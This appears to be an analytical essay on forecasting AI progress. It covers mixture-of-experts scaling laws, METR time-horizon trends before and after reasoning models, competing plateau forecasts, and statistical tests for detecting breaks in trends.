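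*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a model with 1 trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active ones, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Each routed layer has 384 experts to choose from, and the router picks eight, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). With active parameters, the usual formula gives

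6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) = 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using the total instead gives 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 31 times as much. At fivefold growth a year, this mistake would put the model more than two years too far ahead on the compute trend.

Sparse models disrupted the trend in model size. GPT-3, a dense model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Kimi K2, a sparse model, has about six times as many in total but fewer than a fifth as many active ones, and its training took about ten times as much compute. Someone who forecast in 2020 that models would have more parameters by 2025, without specifying which count they meant, would be right about total parameters but wrong about active ones.

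The total parameter count largely determines how much memory the model needs, since the experts have to be available when the router chooses them, and the active count determines most of the arithmetic per token. Neither count gives the training compute on its own. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion total parameters and is sparser than its predecessors, so its active count has probably grown by less than its total.

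### Does the advantage of sparse models fade?

The main early forecast for sparse models came from Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. They trained 168 models, including dense ones for comparison, with up to 512 experts and three methods of routing. Sparse models had a lower loss than dense models with the same active parameters at every size they tried. To extrapolate the results, they fitted a law whose simpler version is

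log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d,

where N is now the number of active parameters and E the number of experts. The term with c lets the benefit of extra experts depend on the size of the model. It came out positive for all three methods, which means that the benefit shrinks as models grow. With the constants for the best method, ten times as many experts reduce the loss by about 10% in a model with 5 million active parameters and by about 6% in one with 1.3 billion. The benefit disappears at 937 billion. For the other two methods, it disappears at 85 billion and 83 billion.

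Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, so a model with 15 million active parameters saw about 8,700 tokens per parameter, while one with 870 million saw only about 150. The benefit could therefore have faded because larger models had less data per parameter, rather than because of their size. The researchers recognised this and expected the cutoffs to rise with more training data.

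In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied both the amount of data and the size of the experts. They reached the opposite conclusion about scale, finding that the advantage of sparse models grows with training compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites their estimate that a sparse model needs 20 times less compute than a dense one to reach the same loss at 10²⁰ FLOP.

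*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) measures the same kind of saving as "efficiency leverage", the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute a sparse one needs. Leverage rose as models activated a smaller share of their experts, and it also rose with compute. To test a law describing these trends, the researchers fitted it only to models with a leverage below six, and it accurately predicted the leverage of models above that range. For a model that activates 3.1% of its experts, the law predicts a leverage of more than seven at 10²² FLOP.

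| Study | Saving in compute over dense models | Effect of greater scale |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues (2022) | Varies with size and number of experts | Shrinks |
| Krajewski and colleagues (2024) | 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP | Grows |
| *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) | More than 7-fold at 10²² FLOP | Grows |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | 2-fold, from earlier literature | Assumed constant |

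The forecast that the advantage would grow has held up better so far, but only in direction. A 20-fold reduction in compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and a sevenfold one at 10²² cannot lie on the same rising curve, so the size of the gain must depend heavily on the design of the experts and on the dense models chosen for comparison. Kimi K2 does not settle the matter either, because its 32 billion active parameters put it below even the lowest cutoff from 2022, and a benefit at that size is compatible with the older law.

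If the advantage grows, the constant factor of two that Gundlach and colleagues assumed is too low for large models. Forethought argues this and concludes that an even larger share of past progress depended on rising compute.

### Which laws needed a new form

Sparse models changed more than the constants. Abnar and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, kept the two power-law terms for parameters and data but added sparsity, the fraction of experts that are inactive. According to the summary in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), their law is

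L = a / N^α + b / D^β + c / (1 − S)^λ + d / ((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e,

where N is the total number of parameters and S is the sparsity. In a dense model S is zero, so the third term becomes a constant and the law goes back to depending on parameters and data alone. The fourth term lets the effect of sparsity vary with model size.

Researchers have not settled on the form of a scaling law for mixture-of-experts models. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* proposes a law with five variables, including both total and active parameter counts, and reports that it fits better than the laws of Abnar, Clark and others on the same data. However, a law with more variables can fit past results more easily, so only testing its predictions on larger models can show whether the extra variables improve forecasts.

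Design rules also change with architecture. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that the best ratio of expert compute to attention compute rises as a power of total compute, with an exponent that depends on sparsity. By its formula, ten times as much total compute raises the best ratio 1.6-fold if half the experts are active and 1.4-fold if one in sixteen is. A developer who used the exponent from a less sparse model would get the ratio wrong by a factor that grows as total compute increases.

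Even a correct scaling law for FLOP can mislead about how long training takes. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that greater sparsity lowered the achievable loss at each of five compute budgets, while the optimal number of active parameters fell and the optimal total rose. But adding experts also increases memory traffic and communication between chips. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* explains that when each expert receives too few tokens at a time, doing less arithmetic no longer shortens the training run. Lower loss also helps some tasks more than others. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) notes that the benefits of sparse models vary widely between tasks.

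| Measure | Recurrent networks to transformers | Dense to sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Still a single number | Split into total and active counts |
| Training compute | Still comparable | Comparable if based on active parameters |
| Loss as a function of compute | Still a power law, with a new constant and exponent | Power-law terms remain, but sparsity becomes a variable |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | Looks smooth because fits spread the jump over years | Depends on the reference model and on scale |

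A forecaster judging how much a new architecture will matter should therefore compare its compute needs with the old one's at several scales. In small experiments, the transformer looked about eight times as efficient as the LSTM, and only the growth of that ratio pointed to a much larger gain. But testing several sizes is not enough if another input stays fixed. Clark and colleagues warned against extrapolating from a single size and tested many, but they trained every model on the same amount of data. This probably led them to forecast that the advantage of sparse models would fade with size, whereas later studies found that it grew.

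## Capability trends and the arrival of reasoning models

Reasoning models usually keep the transformer architecture but change the training. Ho and colleagues call the arrival of these models a paradigm shift. It fits the definition of a paradigm change if the training signal counts as the main technique behind capability, although developers still begin with next-word prediction and add reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. METR's time horizons and Ho and colleagues' capability index both cover the years before and after that date, so forecasters can check how the change affected each trend.

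### From human working times to a time horizon

METR takes the length of a task to be the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on estimates. It then gives each AI model six attempts at every task, with tools for writing and running code, and fits the logistic curve

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where p is the model's predicted chance of success, t is the human working time and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. If β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its time horizon and at 20% of tasks four times as long.

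The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hired to do the tasks had never seen the code before, so they took longer than an experienced employee would. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

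### How new tasks changed the trend

In January 2026, METR revised its task set. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It then remeasured 14 of the 33 models it had tested before.

| Period of the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
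| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR did not remeasure the three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so their original estimates still set the start of the trend line. Among later models, the revision lowered the early estimates and raised the recent ones. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. When the doubling time is calculated from those two models alone, the revision shortens it from 187 days to 148.

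METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between test runs, and slightly to new testing software. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. METR regards the revision as routine maintenance, but a forecaster who extended the trend since 2023 for three years would get a result 3.3 times as high with the revised tasks as with the original ones.

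The revision also raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty for the best models. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 had been 4.4 times the central estimate and is now 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others.

### Past the end of the task set

The revised tasks also soon became too easy to measure the newest models reliably. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a warning that results above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less.

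On 20 November 2026, METR published measurements from a new suite that includes much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 110 days. Most of the suite's human completion times are estimates.

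If we take a working week to be 40 hours, we can split the record into four intervals and calculate a doubling time for each.

| Interval | Time horizon at start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (March 2023 to May 2024) | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 830 days |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (May 2024 to February 2025) | 5 to 60 minutes | 80 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (February to November 2025) | 1 to 5.3 hours | 113 days |
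| Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra (November 2025 to November 2026 at the latest) | 5.3 to about 40 hours | 125 days at most |

Progress seems to have nearly stalled after GPT-4, surged around the time reasoning models arrived, and then settled at a pace clearly faster than the long-run doubling time of 196 days. But the stall and the surge both depend on METR's uncertain estimate of GPT-4o's time horizon, which ranges from 3 to 10 minutes. At 10 minutes, the first doubling time would be 281 days and the second 111, and the surge would no longer stand out from the fast pace that followed. The last doubling time is approximate because it compares results from two different task sets.

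A forecast made in March 2025 by extending the original 212-day doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes would have put the time horizon at 7.4 hours on 20 November 2026. The measured value was about 40 hours, 5.4 times as long, for a log error of 1.7. For a technology improving this fast, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives an ordinary error of between 0.9 and 1.4 over the same period, if their relation between speed and volatility extends to AI. That would make the miss 1.2 to 1.9 times the ordinary error. For DNA sequencing costs, the miss was more than nine times the ordinary error in the four years after the sequencing method changed.

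### An index made from many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues' capability index does not rely on one set of tasks. If enough models have taken several of the same benchmarks, a statistical fit can put all the models and benchmarks on one scale. The model behind the fit is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α reflects how similar the benchmark's questions are in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α at 1, a model one unit above it scores 73%.

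The analysis covers 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, fixes both. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula doesn't use dates or training compute, yet the capability of the leading models rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67).

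The index also tracks METR's measure fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

which explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A gain of 0.55 units then multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, a doubling time of about four months.

A single index score hides differences in what models are good at. Anthropic's Claude models score higher than their index scores would suggest on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Many of the index's benchmarks also test mathematics and reasoning, where reasoning models have improved most.

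### The hindcast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability trend held through the change to reasoning models. They fitted a line to the leading models available at the start of September 2024, days before o1-preview's release, and extended it for a year. The line slightly underestimated the capabilities of the leading models over that year. They chose the date as a worst case because every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

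Whether the error looks small depends on the unit. When the researchers allowed one change in slope, the best fit placed it in April 2024, with the index rising 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. A forecaster who extended the earlier rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 1.81 in June 2024, to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 would have predicted 2.21, which is 0.44 units too low. That gap is small on a graph of the index, but it equals about 15 months of progress at the earlier rate and, by the conversion above, a fivefold error in time horizon. Even with the average slope of 0.55, which later data helped to determine, the predicted time horizon would have been too low by a factor of 2.2.

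We can also use the index to estimate how large a jump the first reasoning models made. OpenAI's o1-mini, released together with o1-preview, scored 2.16 at its high setting. That was 0.35 higher than the previous best model listed by Ho and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out three months earlier. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken a year rather than three months, so AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of about nine months.

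Meanwhile, models without reasoning kept improving. GPT-4.5, a very large one that OpenAI released in early 2025, scored 2.09, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o nine months earlier. That is about 0.40 units a year, slightly faster than the trend before the bend. Two models are limited evidence, but they are consistent with reinforcement learning adding to the old trend rather than replacing one that had stopped.

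### Ge, Bastani and Bastani's rival forecast

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that progress in base models had levelled off and that gains from reasoning had temporarily hidden this. On their account, capability would plateau once those gains also levelled off, unless someone found another breakthrough of similar size. They presented this as a plausible alternative to METR's exponential trend but did not claim to have refuted it.

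The paper first fits a single S-curve to METR's original estimates for 15 leading models. The curve's turning point, after which growth slows, came on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported finding no turning point in the near future. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. The leading models around that date had time horizons of 94 minutes (o3, in April) and 109 minutes (Grok 4, in July), so the fitted ceiling must be about 200 minutes. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of the estimate's range, 5.3 hours, was well above that ceiling.

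Their main model has two S-curves:

h = g₁ × b × (1 + g₂ × r).

Here b is the capability of the base model, r is the contribution of reasoning, and g₁ and g₂ are constants. Both b and r follow S-curves over time, and r is zero for a model without reasoning. Multiplying them reflects the idea that reasoning greatly improves a strong base model but is of little use without one. In the fit, the base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve would reach its own on 6 June 2026.

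A theorem in the paper explains how such a product could pass for an exponential. It concerns a simplified case in which several identical S-curves turn at evenly spaced dates. Before the first of those dates, all the curves grow exponentially, so their product does too, at a rate equal to the sum of theirs. As the curves then flatten one by one, the remaining ones keep the product growing, though more slowly. Once the last has turned, the product can at most quadruple. Someone watching only the product would see years of rapid growth and could easily miss that fewer and fewer curves were responsible for it.

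The theorem doesn't quite describe AI. In the simplified case, growth slows from the first turning point onwards, whereas METR's time horizons grew faster after 2024 than before. The fitted model can reproduce this because its reasoning term is absent until the first reasoning model and has its own steepness. But that flexibility comes from extra parameters, and there are only 15 AI models to fit them to.

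Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the fit on the same data they used to make it. Their measure of fit also favours curves that match the latest models. The two-curve model had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but they calculated these errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to logarithms. On this scale, a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute time horizon counts about 27 times as much as overestimating GPT-2's a hundredfold. The single S-curve, which was the first to fail, had the lowest error, at 27.

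The two-curve forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so measurements since then can test one against the other. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in the data, a doubling time of 196 days gives a time horizon of about 6.4 hours on that date. The reasoning curve would by then have been just past half its ceiling, so it could not quite double again, and the base curve would have had little left to add. That implies a plateau of roughly 13 hours. METR's November result, about a working week, is three times as long. The revised tasks raised recent estimates by at most 55%, too little to explain the difference.

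Base capability does not seem to have levelled off either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that the model's time horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes when it has to answer without writing out any reasoning. An earlier study with the same tasks, using data up to April 2026, had a median forecast of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is rough because the tasks are nearly too easy for it. Reinforcement learning may also improve answers given without written reasoning, in which case the estimate does not measure the base model alone.

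The projection of a plateau was therefore wrong, but the argument behind it has not been tested. Ge and colleagues said that growth would end if breakthroughs stopped, and AI developers may have made breakthroughs in 2026 that they have not published. To test the argument, a forecaster would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to extrapolate a trend whose rate may have just changed. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra allowed for the faster recent pace and forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. Cotra gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

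Cotra withdrew the forecast on 5 March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. The range around that estimate was so wide that Cotra put more weight on the results for individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess for the time horizon by then was more than 100 hours.

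Part of the reasoning was about measuring tasks by how long they take one person. People can rarely split an hour of debugging between several workers, but they routinely divide a month-long project into smaller pieces. If AI agents can do the same, a 500-hour project may be hardly more difficult for them than a 100-hour one, and time horizons could start to rise faster than exponentially. A colleague of Cotra's suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead, so that the extra length of a divisible project would count for less.

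The November measurement of about 40 hours was 1.7 times Cotra's original median and near the top of the original range. The revised guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5, unless models measured before the end of the year do much better. The revision was based on a single, very uncertain data point, and its error was larger than the original forecast's. The comparison isn't exact, because Cotra was forecasting results on tasks like METR's older ones, and the November suite also includes more open-ended work.

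### A one-off gain, a new rate or a product of the measure

If reinforcement learning gave AI a one-off gain, progress should eventually return to a doubling time of around 196 days, on a higher trend line. There is good reason to expect this, because in early 2025 developers thought they could keep scaling up reinforcement learning at its early pace for only one or two more years. Most of that time has passed, but the doubling time since November 2025 is still no more than about 125 days. A one-off gain would by now have to be very large, because the time horizon in November 2026 is about six times as long as it would be on a 196-day trend starting from GPT-4, and 18 times as long as on one starting from GPT-4o.

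A lasting new rate fits the last two intervals better. The pace from February to November 2025 was similar to the pace over the following year, and both were close to the 110 days that METR now reports. But these intervals cover less than two years, and the steady pace may have more than one cause. Gains from reinforcement learning could be fading while other gains replace them, such as those from AI helping with AI research. METR thinks this help is behind much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, though EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence.

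A trend can also jump and change slope at the same time. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models with a sudden gain at Mythos, a new and larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This fit the data quite well, whereas METR had ruled out a jump with no change of slope. Many such combinations will fit a dozen points, and they lead to different forecasts.

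Some of the faster pace probably comes from how it is measured, since new tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Fithian also found that tasks hardly get harder between 2 and 30 minutes in length. The leading models crossed that range between GPT-4 and the end of 2024, which may have exaggerated the surge in those years. This cannot explain the pace since then, because every leading model since early 2025 has had a time horizon of more than 30 minutes. ErnestScribbler points out another possible bias, which would affect the longer tasks. If METR gave its more difficult tasks to stronger professionals, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate. METR has not released the data needed to check this.

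Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the acceleration in three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and so supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The exception was WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. This pattern would be expected if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, but WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. Ho and colleagues dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, which is evidence against that explanation. However, the fitted date is uncertain, and developers may have used some of the new training methods before they released a reasoning model.

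Progress is harder to measure where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations of AI in its November tests, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, staff rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs as borderline, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below the standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index.

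In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 41 times as long as Google's. The 80% threshold may exaggerate the difference. If one real task in five fails for a reason unrelated to its length, such as missing information, a model cannot exceed 80% even on the shortest tasks. The growth rate matters more to a forecaster, because a constant gap would lower the trend without changing its slope. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, but if that continues, the fast doubling times will apply to checkable tasks and not to most research work.

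For checkable software tasks, the evidence favours a real increase in the pace of progress that had not ended by November 2026. Whether it lasts makes a moderate difference over the next year. From 40 hours, the time horizon would reach about 145 hours by November 2027 if the doubling time returned to 196 days, and about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, if the doubling time were 110 days.

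## Judging whether a trend has broken while it is happening

Several new points above a trend line may all reflect a single shock. If the trend has not changed and each point misses the line independently, the chance that four in a row land above it is 1 in 16. In a random walk, where each shock also shifts every later point, the chance is 27%. A forecaster should therefore look first at the gains between successive points. These are independent in a random walk, so the chance that four in a row exceed the old average is again 1 in 16.

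The newest measurements need checking next, because they largely determine whether the trend seems to have broken and are often the least reliable. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, compared with 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier, which implies a doubling time of about 65 days. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 177 days. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. METR also tried other reasonable ways of fitting its data, and most lowered the time horizons of recent models.

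### Fitting two slopes

If the gains still look too large, the forecaster can fit a line that bends once:

ln y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ),

where τ is the date of the break and c is the change in slope. If an outside event fixes τ in advance, as the end of Dennard scaling did for Coyle and Hampton, this is an ordinary regression. The usual test divides the estimate of c by its standard error and calls the change significant if the result, the t-statistic, is above 1.96 or below −1.96. When nothing has changed, that happens about 5% of the time.

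If the break date τ is unknown, the forecaster tries every possible date and keeps the one that fits best. Random scatter nearly always produces a stretch that looks like a bend, and the forecaster will find it by searching this way. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

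Bai and Perron's *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (1998) provides thresholds that account for having searched the record for a break. In the simplest case, a single shift in an average, the t-statistic has to reach about 2.9. This threshold assumes that the search skips the first and last 15% of the record, where a break would have too few points on one side. In a six-year record, the test therefore can't look for a break in the latest 11 months, the period a forecaster most wants to test.

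These thresholds also assume long records, but the records of AI trends are short. A forecaster can set a suitable threshold by simulating a thousand random walks with the old trend's drift and volatility and no break. The forecaster then samples each walk on the real release dates and runs the whole search for a break on it. The share of walks that produce a bend at least as large as the real one is the chance of a false alarm.

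Epoch AI decided whether to include a bend in the trend line using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter. With 15 data points, a bend that adds one slope and one date has to reduce the squared error by about 30% to be included.

### Alarms on simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly a search of this kind would detect a real acceleration in their capability index. They simulated models whose capability rose by 0.55 units a year until the start of 2027 and then rose two, four or eight times as fast. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, estimated its capability from those scores, and fitted a line with one bend at an unknown date. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was a large enough multiple of the slope before it.

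With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise affected the delay most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made little difference. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

In simulations with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, an alarm raises that chance only to 23%, even if the method never misses a real doubling. Rerunning the method after every release creates more chances for a false alarm. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

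The two-to-three-month figure depends on plenty of data. A typical simulation had 600 models over ten years, while METR's revised trend since 2023 is based on 11 leading models.

### The bend in spring 2024

On real data, this method produced the April 2024 break, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio is 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set, so by that standard the method did not detect an acceleration.

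Forecasters took much longer than three months to recognise the change. Kwa and colleagues pointed to a possible acceleration in March 2025, nearly a year after the estimated break. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt judged that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. In January 2026 Cotra still considered it unclear whether the recent pace differed from the long-run one. Epoch AI published evidence of acceleration in April 2026, two years after the estimated break.

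The estimated break came in April, five months before the first reasoning model, but a fit that forces its two lines to meet can date a break too early. If capability jumps by J and then rises faster than before by c a year, the new line extended backwards meets the old one J / c years before the jump. Here c is 0.337, so a jump of 0.14 units in September, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate, would put the meeting point in April. The jump that came with o1-mini was larger, at about nine months of progress, so the April date is only weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

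Epoch AI avoided this problem by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allowed for a jump as well as a change of slope. It compared this fit with seven other curves. It fitted each one to the early data, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added a data point and repeated the process. Across the three measures that accelerated, the separate lines predicted best. They showed a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Developers also adopted heavier reinforcement learning, more compute while answering and written-out reasoning within a few months of one another, as Epoch AI noted, so a break date cannot separate their effects.

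### How much of the past to use

Even a forecaster who is sure that the slope has changed has to decide how much old data to keep. A short window adapts quickly but gives a noisy slope, while a long one gives a stable slope that may be out of date. If r models a year scatter around a line with standard deviation σ, a window of W years gives a slope with a standard error of about

σ × √(12 / (r × W³)).

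If the slope changed partway through the window and a share u of the window falls after the break, the fitted slope reflects only 3u² − 2u³ of the change. That is half the change when half the window falls after the break, and 16% when a quarter does.

The table assumes six models a year, a scatter of 0.3 in natural logarithms, and a slope that increased by 0.6 one year ago. An increase of that size shortens a doubling time of 196 days to roughly 131 days.

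| Window | Slope error from noise | Slope error from old data | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 18 months | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 24 months | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 36 months | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The best of these windows includes six months from before the break. Pesaran and Timmermann explained in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2007) that some data from the old regime can improve a forecast, because the reduction in noise can outweigh the added bias. The benefit is greatest when the break is small and recent. Forecasters rarely know the date or size of the break well enough to calculate the best window, so Pesaran and Timmermann also considered choosing the window by its past forecasting record and averaging the forecasts from several windows.

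A jump in level needs a different correction. The econometricians Clements and Hendry found that such shifts cause much of the error when economic forecasts fail, because a model fitted to old data keeps predicting a return to the old level. Starting the forecast from the latest value, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, prevents this, but any measurement error in that value then carries over into the whole forecast.

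### A working month from three windows

METR's January 2026 update fits doubling times over three time windows, which can be tested by the date each implies for a time horizon of one working month (167 hours). That is about 31 times Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, or five doublings. The table gives those dates, counting from the model's release in November 2025.

| Data used | Doubling time | Working month reached | Forecast for 20 November 2026 |
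|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | 36 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | 89 hours |

The choice of window moves the date by 17 months, but the starting value matters much less. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent time horizons by up to about a fifth. Lowering the starting value by about that much, from 320 minutes to 256, would delay the three dates by only one to two months.

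The first test was Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The longest, middle and shortest windows gave forecasts of about 7, 8 and 9.6 hours for the time horizon at that date. METR's main estimate of 12 hours is closest to the forecast from the shortest window, but the estimate from private tasks alone, 7.2 hours, is closest to the forecast from the longest. A forecaster could not have chosen between the windows on this evidence.

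METR reported about 40 hours on 20 November 2026. The forecast from data since 2023 was too low by a factor of only 1.1, while the forecast from the longest window was too low by a factor of 2.1 and the one from the shortest was too high by a factor of 2.2. Averaging the three growth rates would have given 39 hours, although such close agreement is partly luck.

The middle window may not be the most accurate, because METR's time horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two either way. An error that large could make either of the other windows the best. The ranking also depends on when the models came out, which is some time before METR publishes their results. If the models with a 40-hour time horizon came out before late September, the 89-day doubling time was closer than the 131-day one.

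Two forecasts by other people also did fairly well. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written in response to the January update, put growth at about tenfold a year, which implies 52 hours by 20 November. ryan_greenblatt's doubling time of 135 days for 2025 gives about 26 hours from METR's original estimate for GPT-5 and 40 hours from the revised one. Revising the starting value changed this second forecast more than a modest change in the doubling time would have.

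Restarting the projection from 40 hours in November 2026 brings the dates for reaching a working month closer together. The projected date becomes May 2027 if the doubling time is 89 days, August 2027 if it is 131 days, and December 2027 if it is 196 days.

### Evidence from outside the curve

Because a break test alone gives so many false alarms, a forecaster should also look for evidence from outside the curve. A new technique is most convincing as evidence of a break if engineers had identified it as important before the data departed from the trend. Reinforcement learning partly meets this standard. Kwa and colleagues had listed it by March 2025 among the things that could change the trend, which was after the estimated break but before most of the faster growth.

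Gains at several developers make it less likely that one unusual model caused the bend. The reasoning models that advanced Ho and colleagues' index after October 2024 included OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion when it used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI also checked that more frequent releases had not made progress look faster than it was.

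Agreement between measures helps for a similar reason. An apparent bend is less likely to come from the uneven units that Lewis warns about if it appears on measures built in different ways. But the measures have to be reasonably independent. METR's time horizon and Ho and colleagues' index cover many of the same models, and both lean towards tasks with checkable answers. So the slower recent growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal work should count for more than a bend on another programming benchmark.

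Developers may also have trained their models to do well on popular benchmarks. To check, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report with similar ones they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference equivalent to less than three months of progress and small enough to be due to chance.

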